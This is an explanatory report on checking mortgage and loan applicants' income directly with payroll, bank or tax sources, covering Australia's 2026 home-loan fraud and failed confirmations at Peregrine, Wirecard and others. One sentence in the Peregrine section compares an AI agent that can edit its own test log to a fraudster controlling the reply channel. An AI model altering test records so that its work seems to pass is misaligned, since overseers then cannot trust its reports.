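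Chan and colleagues used all the employment enquiries that car lenders sent to Equifax in 2016 and 2017. They compared applicants before and after their employer joined, and used employers that joined at other times to account for general trends. This comparison is valid only if applicants from both sets of employers would otherwise have followed the same trend and the mix of applicants didn't change. The trends were parallel before employers joined, and applicants' average income and credit score stayed about the same afterwards.

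The share of applicants who got a loan rose from 35.5% to 48.1%, and from 12.4% to 30.4% among those with credit scores below 500. Interest rates went up only slightly. Borrowers fell behind on payments more often because lenders had accepted riskier people, but Chan and colleagues estimated that lenders' profits still rose by 19.6%.

Lenders had evidently been turning away many people whose jobs were real but hard to confirm. Direct verification helped these applicants by getting their true claims accepted. One of the four researchers worked for Equifax, which sells the data, but the study's design is much stronger than simply comparing validated and unvalidated loans.

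But the study doesn't measure false income, and missed payments can't be used as a proxy for it when lenders are also taking on riskier borrowers. No published study appears to have used this kind of comparison to test whether direct verification reduces false income on mortgages. Fannie Mae could do so by comparing borrowers at each employer before and after the employer joined the database, with auditors checking both groups in the same way.

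### What auditors still find

Lenders audit some of their loans after closing, and ACES Quality Management, which sells software for these audits, pools the results. Its *Mortgage QC Industry Trends Report* (2026) defines a critical defect as one that would make a loan uninsurable or ineligible for sale. Auditors found critical defects in 1.64% of the loans they reviewed from the second quarter of 2026 (Berg, 2026, *ACES Mortgage QC Industry Trends Report for 2026-Q2*). Problems with income or employment made up 23.18% of critical defects, more than any other category.

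The last two columns below combine these shares, assuming one critical defect per defective loan.

| Quarter | Loans with a critical defect | Income and employment, share of defects | Calculation errors, share of those | Income and employment defects per 10,000 loans | Calculation errors per 10,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 1.38% | 21.52% | 39.58% | 30 | 12 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.71% | 20.07% | 45.28% | 34 | 16 |
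| Q2 2026 | 1.64% | 23.18% | 51.43% | 38 | 20 |

Auditors found a serious income or employment defect in roughly one loan in 260, and about half of these were mistakes in calculating income. ACES Quality Management had credited automated tools from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with reducing such mistakes in late 2025, but the mistakes became more common again over the next two quarters. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, but the increase doesn't support ACES's explanation.

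Lenders choose which files to audit, and the mix of loans they choose differs from the mix in the market. Refinanced loans were 20.83% of the files reviewed in the second quarter but 36.51% of lending by value, and they made up a larger share of defects than of files reviewed. Adjusting for this difference would raise the overall defect rate from 1.64% to about 1.8%.

The audits may also miss the best forgeries. An auditor who recalculates income from a payslip will notice if the underwriter miscalculated it, but a convincing fake payslip will pass again unless the auditor asks the employer. Lee (2026), in *Surging mortgage rates heighten fraud risk indicators*, reported that the property-data company Cotality had found warning signs of fraud in one of every 119 applications. That is more than twice the rate of income and employment defects in the audits, but the warning signs cover more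 than income and don't confirm fraud.

Income errors also remain expensive for lenders. Milliman, an actuarial firm, noted that in data up to early 2026, problems with income and with the property securing the loan together accounted for more than half of the loans Freddie Mac made lenders buy back. None of these counts separates lies from honest mistakes, or validated incomes from unvalidated ones.

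## Who and what direct verification misses

A lender can check a borrower's income at its source only if someone has a record of it, the record contains what the lender needs to know, the borrower consents, the law lets the record-holder reply, and the reply is worth the fee. Otherwise, the lender has to go back to reading documents, and dishonest borrowers can seek out such cases. Australian law forbids the tax office from sending a person's income records to a lender, even if that person asks it to. In 2026, Australia's banks found a large number of home loans that may be based on false incomes.

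### Income without a usable record

Equifax counted 217 million active records in The Work Number, its payroll database, in mid-2026. That is more than the number of people with jobs in the United States, which is about 160 million. A nurse who works at two hospitals can have two active records, and someone who has left a job can keep an active record until the employer updates it. At an average of 1.5 active records per person, the database would cover about 145 million people. The total doesn't show how many people the database covers or which borrowers are missing.

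People without an employer are the most likely to be missing, including from public records. *What Works for Employment Records* (Levy Yeyati, Camisassa and Seyal, 2025) reports that the wage records American states collect for unemployment insurance mostly leave out gig work, self-employment and independent contracting, and arrive six to nine months late. Employers can widen the gap by misclassifying staff as contractors, who can then drop out of payroll data while doing the same job. The paper describes a Brazilian scheme that let employers cut costs this way, although it was meant to bring self-employed people into the formal economy.

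Other borrowers have real income that bank and tax records don't fully show. A graduate who starts work next month has a contract but no pay history. A cleaner paid in cash may earn as much as she claims, but her bank sees only what she deposits and the tax office only what she declares.

Sometimes a record exists but doesn't settle the claim. Suppose a woman owns 40% of an American partnership that made a profit of $200,000. Her tax return shows $80,000 as her share, even if the firm paid her only $30,000 of it. A lender can't tell from the return, though it is accurate, how much she can spend on a mortgage. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter® (DU®) validation service* (2023), a guide for lenders, listed income from partnerships and corporations as ineligible for validation, along with rent and military pay. The service could validate a sole proprietor's income from tax transcripts. Fannie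 Mae has since added military pay to a newer method based on deposits.

According to Fannie Mae, the service works only for conventional loans, which excludes government-backed loans from the Federal Housing Administration, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Rural Development programme. Even if a soldier using a veterans' loan has a clear pay record, his lender can order a report on it but doesn't get Fannie Mae's comparison or its protection against having to buy the loan back.

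### Refusals and fees

Some honest borrowers refuse to share their records because they distrust the lender's security or don't want their employer to know they are moving. The lender can't tell them apart from borrowers who refuse because the record would expose a lie. As more honest people consent, refusal becomes stronger evidence of dishonesty, so the lender offers the remaining honest refusers worse terms or rejects them.

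For several years, Australia's Consumer Data Right has let customers tell their bank to send their records directly to another company. Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, said that bank customers had more than 660,000 ongoing authorisations in August 2025, according to The Adviser, a trade publication for mortgage brokers. That was 132% more than a year earlier but still few for a country of about 27 million people, especially since one customer can give several authorisations.

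The price of verification leaves incomes unchecked mainly on small loans. Suppose a payroll report costs $60 and 1% of applicants overstate their income badly enough to default. If each of those defaults would cost a mortgage lender $40,000, reports that caught all of them would save an average of $400 per application. On a $2,000 personal loan, where the lender might lose $1,500, they would save only $15. That lender would do better not to check income, or to check it only when something else looks wrong. It also has to pay for reports on applicants who never take out a loan.

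### Suspect loans at Australia's banks

On February 27, 2026, the *Australian Financial Review* reported that Commonwealth Bank had identified concerns about roughly A$1 billion of its home loans and had gone to the police. In a March briefing for a minister, later released under freedom of information law, Treasury (2026) traced the discovery to allegations that emerged in August 2025 that a group known as the Penthouse Syndicate had obtained about A$150 million in fraudulent loans from National Australia Bank. Commonwealth Bank then appears to have reviewed its own lending more closely.

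AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, told Treasury that third parties had produced the false information, possibly including accountants and the referrers who send mortgage customers to banks. A forgery detector won't catch a letter in which a real accountant confirms an income that doesn't exist, because the letter isn't forged.

In *Australian banks seek direct access to ATO data*, Johnson described why borrowers were tempted to overstate their income. Interest rates had risen three times in 2026, and the major banks had become reluctant to lend more than five times a borrower's pre-tax salary. At that limit, someone who earns A$100,000 can borrow A$500,000. Claiming to earn A$120,000 would let her borrow another A$100,000, which may decide whether she can buy a home in Sydney.

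Several totals for the fraud are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About A$150 million | Loans that one group allegedly obtained from National Australia Bank |
| About A$1 billion | Home loans that Commonwealth Bank considers suspect |
| "Potentially hundreds of millions" | Suspected fraudulent loans that AUSTRAC found in combined data from ten banks |
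| Up to A$4 billion | Press estimate of the five biggest lenders' exposure |

*Senate inquiry backs ATO data sharing in CDR* (Barnes, 2026) attributes the last figure to the *Australian Financial Review*. *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) describes it as exposure across the five biggest lenders, meaning money lent on loans under suspicion. It isn't money lost, because some of the borrowers may be honest, others may keep paying, and the bank can sell the homes of those who don't. Australians owe more than A$2 trillion on home loans, so even A$4 billion would be less than 0.2% of the total.

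AUSTRAC's figure for ten banks is lower than Commonwealth Bank's figure for itself, even though an AUSTRAC note from March includes Commonwealth Bank among the ten lenders it was working with. AUSTRAC may have counted only loans with stronger evidence or with links between banks, but it didn't explain its method in the announcement. Adding the figures together would count many loans more than once.

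### Comparing applications across ten banks

AUSTRAC's project, Operation Claw, ran through the Fintel Alliance, a partnership in which banks and government agencies share intelligence. The Alliance sent Commonwealth Bank's information to the other lenders, asked each what it held on the same matters, and analysed the replies together. By mid-August 2026, AUSTRAC had publicly reported inflated incomes, misrepresented employment, and business activity that was invented or that nobody could verify. The same brokers, accountants and law firms kept appearing in applications to different banks. AUSTRAC found no evidence of widespread money laundering.

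Brendan Thomas, AUSTRAC's chief executive, said, "Each bank may see only one fragment." If an accountant vouched for three dubious businesses at each of ten banks, three letters would not worry any one bank, but thirty letters describing similar new businesses might worry all of them. Comparing letters across banks helps most with self-employed borrowers, for whom a payroll query would return nothing.

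Like the American studies that compared stated and taxed incomes by neighbourhood, pooled data can help banks decide where to look more closely, but it doesn't establish anyone's income. An honest accountant who specialises in small builders could also have thirty clients applying for mortgages, and the pattern would look much the same until someone checked whether the builders had customers.

Direct verification can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. This sharing did not require the borrowers' consent. AUSTRAC passed names to police and regulators for intelligence purposes, and reported that some banking relationships had already ended. In its announcement, AUSTRAC mentioned no way for a customer to contest a bank's suspicion.

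### How much of the fraud involved AI

Treasury told the minister that the only known signs of AI use in the Commonwealth Bank case came from media commentary. Industry contacts had said forgers still made most false documents by "traditional" methods. Treasury called this advice anecdotal, expected investigators to learn more, and thought AI had strong potential to help forgers.

Public statements soon became more alarming. PYMNTS reported that Simone Constant, a commissioner at the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, wrote to financial firms on May 8 that AI-related fraud was "here now". The Australian Banking Association told a Senate committee that AI was rapidly amplifying income misrepresentation and that crime syndicates "may be using AI at scale". In August, Experian's fraud chief gave Tchetchenian his warning about AI fakes. These press reports contain no count of AI-made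 documents in Australian loan files.

Luci Ellis, Westpac's chief economist, was more restrained. According to Barnes, she told the committee that the proposal was about "heading off a problem that could become much bigger". Her bank also wanted access to tax data, so she had a reason to describe the present danger as severe. Her account is more credible than the association's because she didn't.

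Equifax's Australian listings for false documents rose by 14.3% in 2025, while fraud listings from brokers and other third parties fell by 4.6%, after rising by 16.0% the year before, The Adviser reported. Equifax concluded that more applicants were committing fraud themselves. But its figures don't show how people made the false documents. They also count only the fraud that lenders noticed and recorded, so they could easily leave out a scheme that had not yet been discovered, such as the one at Commonwealth Bank.

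In an October survey, 18% of 1,018 Australians said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan. OurTop10, a research platform, commissioned the survey, and the survey company PureProfile ran it online. Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) contradicts its own headline by noting that the survey didn't separate truthful uses of AI from false ones. A borrower could have answered yes whether she had used a chatbot to tidy up a letter from her employer or to double her stated salary. OurTop10's head of research, Mansour Soltani, argues that banks should get tax data with borrowers' consent.

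Martin reports that bank statements were the most common document, at 10%, followed by employment documents at 9% and payslips or other proof of income at 6%. Three percent had used AI on a rival lender's rate offer, probably to bargain with. Respondents could choose more than one type of document.

The age figures also fit poorly with Martin's description of the sample as nationally representative. The survey found that 56% of Gen Z respondents and 36% of Millennials had used AI this way. About a fifth of Australian adults belong to Gen Z and more than a quarter are Millennials, so those two groups alone would bring the total to about 21%, above the reported 18%, even if nobody older had done so. Information Age describes the sample as borrowers, which fits the results better because fewer young people have mortgages, but the 18% doesn't measure fraud under either description.

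Some Australians were misstating their finances on mortgage applications long before they had chatbots. In a 2017 survey by the investment bank UBS, about a third of borrowers said their applications had not been completely truthful, according to SBS's *One-third of Australians don't tell the whole truth on mortgage applications*. UBS suggested requiring borrowers to present their tax returns.

The argument for direct verification doesn't depend on how many forgers use AI. If forgers fooled the banks with ordinary editing software and cooperative accountants, inspection was already failing, and better image generators will only make forgery easier.

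### Why the tax office can't reply

Australian lenders have to take reasonable steps to verify a borrower's finances, and Treasury says they can't assume that the borrower's documents are right. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) would be a natural source to check them against, because employers report wages to it from their payroll software under a system called Single Touch Payroll, and self-employed people file tax returns.

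But as Johnson explained, the Taxation Administration Act 1953 makes it illegal for the ATO to disclose a taxpayer's information to a lender, even if she consents. She can download her own records and send the lender a PDF, but she could change the figures first, which she couldn't do if the ATO sent them directly.

The secrecy exists because people and businesses have to tell the tax office things they would tell nobody else, and they may be less candid if they expect the information to be shared. Treasury (2024) asked in an earlier consultation whether the tax office should be able to share more information with specified bodies for purposes other than tax. The Institute of Public Accountants (2025) replied that confidentiality was integral to the system. It wanted Parliament to specify in the act what information could be shared, with whom and when, rather than leave those decisions to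 a minister. A narrow amendment for income checks could meet that demand.

Lenders and brokers want such a change. Their associations wrote to the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asking for access, with consent, to tax returns and notices of assessment, which state a person's taxable income for the year. The Adviser's *Calls mount to use ATO data in open banking to reduce fraud risk* reported that they also wanted company registry data. That would help with invented businesses, since a lender could at least check whether a company existed and who its directors were.

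In May 2026, the federal budget set aside A$62 million over two years for the Consumer Data Right. Campaigners welcomed this as support for sharing tax data, but The Adviser's *Budget backs ATO data sharing in CDR push* reports that the money is also for broadening participation in the whole scheme. The government promised only to "explore the potential" of letting people share their tax records.

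The four largest banks put their case to a Senate committee on productivity in July. In its interim report in August, the committee recommended adding tax data to the scheme and asked the government to consider amending the secrecy law, which the committee can't change itself. Barnes reported that the tax office supported using its data to help where appropriate.

Treasury consulted on the expansion late in the year. In a submission reported in November, the Mortgage and Finance Association of Australia, which represents brokers, asked for access from a borrower's first meeting with her broker (Tchetchenian, 2026, *MFAA presses Treasury to bring ATO data into CDR*). The association argued that the present scheme covers balances, transactions and debts but doesn't consistently supply the income and tax information needed to assess a loan. Lenders can try to infer a salary from deposits, but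 a borrower can stage deposits through a real account.

Brokers write 81.6% of new home loans, according to *Broker bodies spell out what to do when loan documents look altered* (Martin, 2026). If tax data reached only the bank, brokers would still collect payslips to work out what a client could borrow, and the client might discover only at the last stage that her figures didn't match the tax data.

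### Singapore's consent system

The Senate committee named Norway, Finland, Estonia, Singapore and the United States as countries where lenders can already use tax data. In Singapore, a loan applicant can use a government service called Myinfo instead of uploading documents. She logs in with her national digital identity, sees which items the bank has requested, and agrees to send them. The government then fills in the bank's form from its own records, which can include her tax assessments and her employer's contributions to the compulsory savings scheme. She can refuse to send a figure but can't edit it.

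The Australian Banking Association cites Singapore's Myinfo and the American tax transcript service as precedents. They show that a government can build such a channel and that banks will use it. Neither the association nor the committee's report, as Barnes describes it, gives a measurement of how much false income these systems prevented. Myinfo also has the usual gaps, since a recent arrival may have no tax assessment to send.

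### Objections to sharing tax data

Angel Zhong, a finance professor at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that consent would stop being voluntary if lenders made it a condition of getting a mortgage. Lenders could instead accept other documents, on the same terms, from anyone who refused, but liars would then refuse too and send forged payslips. If lenders were stricter with people who refused, most people would feel they had to agree. A scheme therefore has to give up some freedom to refuse or leave some room for forged documents.

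Zhong also worried that lenders would use the data for marketing or pricing, and that a new channel for tax records would attract hackers. The brokers' association accepts part of this argument. It asked Treasury to choose the information that lending requires rather than start from people's entire tax records.

The Financial Rights Legal Centre raised a related concern earlier, when the government proposed letting customers' bank data pass from the Consumer Data Right system to "trusted advisers", including mortgage brokers, many of whom didn't have to follow basic privacy law. The centre asked why the government had spent years building a secure system only to let data leave it. It also opposed automatically including joint account holders in data sharing, partly because of the risk to people facing financial abuse. An abusive partner could likewise pressure someone into releasing tax records,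 and a consent screen would not fully protect them.

Zhong prefers a "verify, don't share" design, in which the lender would send the income the borrower declared and the tax office would reply only whether it broadly matched. If a borrower declared A$90,000 and had A$88,000 on record, the tax office might answer yes, and the lender would never see her deductions or investments. This would greatly reduce what a hacker could steal from the lender.

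The tax office would have to limit how often a lender could ask. If lenders could ask whether someone earned at least a given amount, eight questions would locate any income below A$256,000 to within A$1,000, because each answer halves the range. Yes-or-no answers also work better for wages than for business income. A lender assessing a self-employed borrower would need to see more of her tax return to learn whether profits are falling and how much of the reported cost is cash she could still spend.

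If direct data become the normal way to prove income, lenders may come to see people without usable tax records as slow, expensive or suspicious. New migrants and people who have just started a business would be in this position through no fault of their own. The American car-loan study by Chan and colleagues suggests that lenders already turn away good borrowers whose jobs they can't easily confirm. But the Australian Banking Association suggests that sharing welfare payment records could help low-income households prove they have a steady income from benefits.

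### What Australian tax data would catch

Direct access to payroll data would probably have exposed many of the simpler false claims in the Australian cases, such as a real employee's claim to earn A$20,000 more than she did. It would have been less useful against fake business owners, because people who are self-employed often have no payroll record. The lender would also need the applicant's tax returns, activity statements and company records.

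A lender who checked those records would catch a business that existed only on a loan application. The check would be less reliable if an accountant had also filed tax returns for the business. The tax due on an invented profit should deter many people from filing such returns, as in the United States. But a return puts income on record before anyone pays the tax, so a lender would also want to know whether the borrower had paid.

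Tax records also don't show who is repaying a loan. AUSTRAC found cases where the money to complete the purchase and make the repayments came from offshore or from third parties. A borrower funded this way may never miss a payment, so a bank that waited for defaults would not discover that her stated income was false.

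## Cases in which the independent check failed

Asking an outside source can still produce a false pass. The party being checked may control the channel, or the source may lie. The record may be wrong, or it may be accurate but not support the claim. Sometimes the source can't answer, and sometimes everyone relies on the same source. Court and regulatory cases can't show how often such failures happen, because they include only the schemes that somebody discovered, one of them after nearly 20 years.

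### Intercepted letters to a bank

Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, kept its customers' money at U.S. Bank. To verify the balance, Peregrine's auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, mailed a confirmation form and got it back apparently signed by a bank employee. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), found that Peregrine's own accounting staff had prepared the form and the envelope and told her where to send it. The address was a post office box that Russell Wasendorf, Peregrine's owner and chief executive, secretly controlled. He had forged the signature. Peregrine's accounts for 2011 were overstated by more than $215 million.

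Veraja-Snelling's client had supplied the address for her request to the bank and so controlled the channel. The check looked independent because she mailed the request herself and the bank seemed to have answered it. An AI agent has similar control over a test log that it can edit.

The National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, also wrote to U.S. Bank, but its check failed too. A person familiar with the case told Fox Business that Wasendorf had intercepted those letters as well (*Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*). Peregrine had reported well over $200 million on deposit, but the account held about $5 million.

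In 2012 the association pressed Wasendorf to allow electronic confirmation, in which the request and reply pass through an online service instead of the mail. He resisted, then agreed. That July he attempted suicide and left a signed confession. In it, as quoted in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*, he said the forgeries had begun nearly 20 years earlier. A court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison, and the CFTC permanently barred Veraja-Snelling from practising before it.

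Much of the credit given to electronic confirmation comes from the company that sold it, whose founder gave his account in Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012). The timing supports him, and Accounting Today's *The End of a 20-Year-Old Fraud* also tied the collapse directly to the new requirement. But Veraja-Snelling might have exposed the fraud years earlier with a simpler step, looking up the bank's address herself.

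### Fake customer email addresses

Lenders now allege a similar deception, carried out by email. HPS Investment Partners, a private lender that BlackRock bought in 2025, began lending in 2020 to companies linked to the telecom entrepreneur Bankim Brahmbhatt. It had lent them about $430 million by August 2024, and Biswas reported that the French bank BNP Paribas had funded roughly half. The collateral was receivables, or money that large telecom companies supposedly owed on unpaid invoices.

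To check that the invoices were real, HPS hired Deloitte to contact customers at random and later hired another accounting firm, CBIZ, for yearly audits, according to International Business Times UK. The customers appeared to confirm their debts by email. In July 2025 an HPS analyst noticed something wrong with the domain of one email address, according to The Currency's *How fake invoices duped BlackRock unit into a $400 million loan*. Messages supposedly from the Belgian company BICS had come from belgacomics.com instead of its real domain, bics.com. BICS confirmed that the messages were fraudulent. Investigators hired by HPS then concluded that every customer email used to verify invoices since 2023 was fake, according to Business Today's *BlackRock thought it backed a telecom empire* (2025).

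Nobody has proved these allegations in court, and Brahmbhatt's lawyer disputed them, Asianet Newsable reported. The alleged scale has grown as investigators have gone through the files. In their 2025 complaint, the lenders alleged that more than $26 million in receivables had been confirmed from fake domains, according to Nicholson's *BlackRock’s HPS Among Lenders Suing Telecom Exec for Alleged $500M Fraud*. By November 2026, the borrowing companies, which had gone into bankruptcy, were also suing Brahmbhatt, alleging 26 fabricated confirmations in the names of 18 telecom companies, covering about $158 million, according to Bar & Bench's *Gujarat High Court freezes Bankai Group CEO's assets*. The Indian court froze his assets because the companies had shown an arguable case, which is a much lower standard than proof of fraud.

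If both accounting firms used contact details that came from the borrower, hiring the second would have added little. Taking each customer's address from its own website, or phoning its switchboard, should have exposed the fake domains. The analyst caught them by inspecting an email address closely, after the confirmation checks had missed them. Nicholson adds that after the lenders confronted Brahmbhatt, his side allegedly sent their auditor more fabricated emails.

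### A trustee who confirmed money he didn't hold

Wirecard was a German payments company worth €24.6 billion in September 2018. It claimed that a trustee held large sums for it in escrow accounts in Asia. For several years the trustee was Citadelle, a small Singapore firm, and Wirecard's auditor, EY, wrote to Citadelle to confirm the balances.

In March 2016, EY received a true answer from outside Wirecard but let the company explain it away. R. Shanmugaratnam, director of the trustee Citadelle, told EY in writing that he held no money for Wirecard, although Wirecard's accounts showed about €150 million at Citadelle. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that EY then asked Wirecard to clarify. Wirecard's head of accounting replied that the trustee had meant only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and promised a second confirmation. Citadelle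 confirmed the €150 million the same day.

Shanmugaratnam then issued 13 letters falsely confirming a total of more than €1.1 billion, according to Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted and Sentenced for Falsification of Accounts* (2026). Oliver Bellenhaus, a Wirecard executive who became a prosecution witness, testified that in later years he had made the false statements and confirmations himself. Citadelle then sent them to EY. The letters did come from the trustee, but the figures in them came from Wirecard. A court sentenced Shanmugaratnam to ten years in prison and a British businessman who had helped him to six and a half, according to The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026).

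Another Singapore director signed seven letters to Wirecard at Shanmugaratnam's request without looking at his own firm's bank balance, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted and Jailed Four Weeks for Failing to Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024). He may never have known what he was confirming. Someone who receives such a letter can't tell whether the signer consulted a record.

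The trustee looked independent because it was a separate firm in another country, but the ledger of the bank that was supposed to hold the money was a better source than the trustee's word. EY didn't ask the Singapore bank directly. By 2020 the missing money had grown to €1.9 billion, and documents listed it at two banks in the Philippines. This time EY asked one of them, the Bank of the Philippine Islands, which replied that the certificate attributed to it was "bogus", according to Inquirer's *BPI, BDO*. Wirecard collapsed within days. It admitted that the €1.9 billion and half of its stated revenue did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022).

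Asking the bank in 2016 would probably have ended the Wirecard fraud four years earlier, although the reliability of the answer depends on who at the bank gives it. The head of BDO Unibank, the other Philippine bank, told Fortune (2020) that a rogue employee had falsified documents and forged officers' signatures. The bank could expose him because its own records contained no Wirecard account.

Lenders may still rely on middlemen in this way. In June 2026, Manhattan prosecutors charged six people and two companies with taking $76.4 million from commercial lenders. Hoodline's *Manhattan DA Says $76M ‘Phantom Invoice’ Plot Bled Lenders Dry* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege a supposedly third-party escrow service was in effect the defendants' own bank.

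### Invented employers

Two real estate agents in Atlanta, Eric Hill and Robert Kelske, used fictitious employers to help more than 100 unqualified buyers get mortgages. According to the federal housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG), some participants altered bank statements to show wage deposits and made matching payslips. Others answered when lenders phoned or emailed to verify the jobs.

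A lender had three pieces of evidence, including one it had sought out itself. They agreed because a single group had produced them all. The Department of Justice's *Real estate agent sentenced* (2022) put the fraudulent loans at more than $21 million, and government mortgage insurance had paid over $850,000 in claims on those that defaulted. The Real Deal's *Atlanta real estate ring convicted for $21 million in fraudulent mortgage loans* (2022) reported that prosecutors charged 12 people and convicted all of them.

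HousingWire's *Ringleader of elaborate mortgage fraud scheme gets 10 years in prison* describes a group that used dozens of phone numbers, websites and mail addresses to make employers, lawyers, notaries and insurers all appear to be taking part. A lender could have called five of the numbers and heard consistent answers each time.

Fannie Mae began publishing the names of suspected fake employers, starting in California, in alerts such as *Misrepresentation of Borrower Employment Scheme* (2018). The list had 65 names by January 2020, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae adds new entities to fake-employer list* (2020). A fake employer is added to such a list only after someone has detected it, and a fraudster can easily switch to a new name. Mortgage Professional America reported that Fannie Mae also told lenders to verify that the workplace "actually exists".

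Lenders following that advice would have caught the Atlanta employers, provided they didn't rely on the phone number in the application. They would not have caught the company owned by the janitor's sister, which did exist, or the real accountants suspected of vouching for false incomes in Australia's Operation Claw. An IRS wage transcript is a stronger test, since an invented employer is unlikely to have reported wages.

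In *True Lies*, Freddie Mac describes how its investigator visited employers named in loan files from one mortgage broker and found that the workplaces were real but the paperwork was fake. A nail salon owner said that her business had not issued the payslips in the file. A restaurant owner said that the borrower described as a chef was a cleaner, and that the payslip carried the logo of a payroll company he had never used. Three borrowers who worked at different salons had employment forms in the same handwriting, so the forms had presumably never reached their employers.

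Inspection also helped here, because Freddie Mac's staff chose the files to investigate after noticing how alike the borrowers' histories looked. Some borrowers were surprised to learn that their files contained false figures, and the investigator traced the problem files to a contract worker at the broker. If a lender had accused the borrowers, it would have accused some who didn't know about the fraud.

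### Real deposits and a false story

A lender can reach the right bank through a secure channel, receive an accurate answer and still believe something false. PYMNTS warned that a borrower could pass real salary deposits through a real account for several months before applying. The bank would correctly report regular income, and forged payslips could match that report. PYMNTS didn't identify a borrower who had done this, so its warning is better evidence that the check has a weakness than that borrowers are exploiting it.

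Courts have dealt with a simpler version, in which someone lends the borrower money to raise their bank balance. Delta Homes, a mortgage broker in the Sacramento area, submitted false loan applications between 2004 and 2007. The Department of Justice said that the company's president and two employees gave borrowers money to inflate their bank accounts. In New Jersey, a property investor named Simpson and his partners moved money into buyers' accounts to cover their deposits. They also made fake bank statements and employment records, according to HUD OIG, and the loans caused losses of more than $1 million.

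Suppose a lender asks a bank whether a borrower has $20,000. The bank correctly confirms that she does, but the money is there because her broker sent it last week. The lender wanted to know whether she had saved the money and could keep it, and her balance doesn't show that. A better forgery detector or a more secure connection to the bank wouldn't help.

A lender could catch the borrowed $20,000 by asking for the account's history as well as its balance, and asking who sent any large deposit. Staged wages are harder to catch because the history also looks right. The lender would need payroll or tax records as well.

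### Wrong, outdated and stolen records

Borrowers can't edit the credit report that a bureau sends to a lender, but they can dispute its contents. American law lets identity-theft victims have debts they never took on removed from their reports, and a group operating in Texas abused this protection. Right Now Oregon's *California man sentenced to 10 years* (2025) describes how the group recruited people with poor credit, filed false identity-theft claims to improve their credit records, and submitted fake payslips for loans. The IRS's *Ringleader sentenced in multimillion-dollar fraud operation which saddled victims with crushing debt* says the same operation used shell companies and stand-in buyers to obtain mortgages across the country.

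The lenders received a genuine report from the bureau through a channel that borrowers couldn't tamper with, but the group had already corrupted the record. Asking the original creditors about recently removed debts might have exposed the scheme. It would also have made life harder for real victims of identity theft, who need lenders to disregard those debts.

Honest mistakes can have similar effects. In 2022 Equifax disclosed that a coding error had made it give lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks. It said fewer than 300,000 people's scores had moved by 25 points or more. A lender would have had no reason to doubt a score that came straight from the bureau, but might have noticed if it differed greatly from another bureau's score.

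A record can also be accurate when the lender requests it and wrong by the time the lender pays out. Gallucci (2018) reported that Michael Arroyo, a New York real estate broker, was sentenced to 21 months in prison for "shotgunning", which means applying to several banks at once for loans secured on the same home. The scheme cost banks $3.5 million. Each bank presumably saw a report that did not yet show the other loans. Checking again just before paying out would help only if the other banks had already recorded their loans. A shared register of pending applications would reveal the duplicate applications more reliably.

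When an applicant uses a stolen identity, the record may be complete and current but describe someone else. If a thief applies for a loan in the name of a nurse who earns $6,000 a month, her employer will truthfully confirm her job and salary. The lender still needs to check separately that the applicant is the nurse.

### Sources that can't answer

EY has defended its failure to check with Wirecard's bank in Singapore by saying that the country's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee, Citadelle, instead. But Singapore's banking law lets a bank disclose a customer's information with the customer's written permission, so EY could have asked Citadelle for that permission. A refusal would have been a serious warning about a trustee that supposedly held hundreds of millions of euros.

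Other sources become unavailable even when no one has done anything suspicious. When the US government shut down in December 2018, the IRS stopped processing lenders' requests for tax transcripts until it recalled staff in January. Lenders that normally relied on transcripts had to delay loans or use the tax returns that borrowers supplied.

Delay costs honest borrowers money, and some lose the house they want to buy, so lenders have good reasons to lend without waiting for the transcript. But an unanswered request provides no evidence about a borrower's income, and the lender's file should show the income as unverified. A lender could also request the transcript after making the loan, once the IRS reopened. This would be too late to prevent loans based on false claims, but it would show how many had been made.

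### Dependence on one provider

Confirmation.com, the electronic service that helped expose Peregrine, created another weakness, dependence on a single service. In 2012 Fortune described it as practically the only provider in its market. Some banks and other parties later began answering auditors only through a particular service, as the New York accountants' society NYSSCPA noted when relaying guidance from the US audit regulator. The accounting firm Rehmann says that some financial institutions no longer answer paper requests. If such a service goes down, auditors may have no other way to reach those banks, and if someone corrupts it, auditors could accept false balances in many audits at once.

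Equifax's payroll database, The Work Number, presents a similar risk in lending. If its record of a borrower is wrong, two lenders who query it will get the same error, so the second check adds almost nothing to the first. A dominant provider can also raise its fees, because lenders may have no other source for a particular employer's records.

Collecting so many people's records in one place also attracts thieves. In 2017 hackers stole the personal details of more than 140 million people from Equifax, including Social Security numbers and dates of birth. That October the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that these two details were enough to view the pay history of a large share of American workers on The Work Number's website. This exposed workers' pay rather than confirming false claims, but stolen details like these also help someone apply for a loan in another person's name.

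Using several providers would reduce the damage from an outage, but by less if they all copy the same payroll company's files. Lenders can keep a way to contact employers directly as a backup, but few will maintain one they hardly ever use.

### The auditors' standard

Audit rules already required auditors to control the confirmation process when Veraja-Snelling let her client address the envelope. The Federal Register (2023) records that the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, kept finding problems with confirmations and had brought cases against auditors who lost control of the process. It responded with a new standard. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) applies to audits of financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. To confirm a company's cash, an auditor follows roughly these steps:

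1. The auditor chooses which balances to confirm and identifies someone outside the company who knows the answer. If she is aware of a reason that this person might mislead her, she must take it into account.
2. She makes sure that the request has the right address and sends it directly. She may leave the amount blank so that the other party has to fill it in.
3. She receives the reply directly. If it goes to anyone else, she asks the sender to send it again.
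4. She looks for signs that somebody intercepted or altered the exchange, such as a reply from a different address or one with no signature.
5. If she gets no reliable answer, she looks for other evidence, for example by viewing the account on the bank's own secure website.

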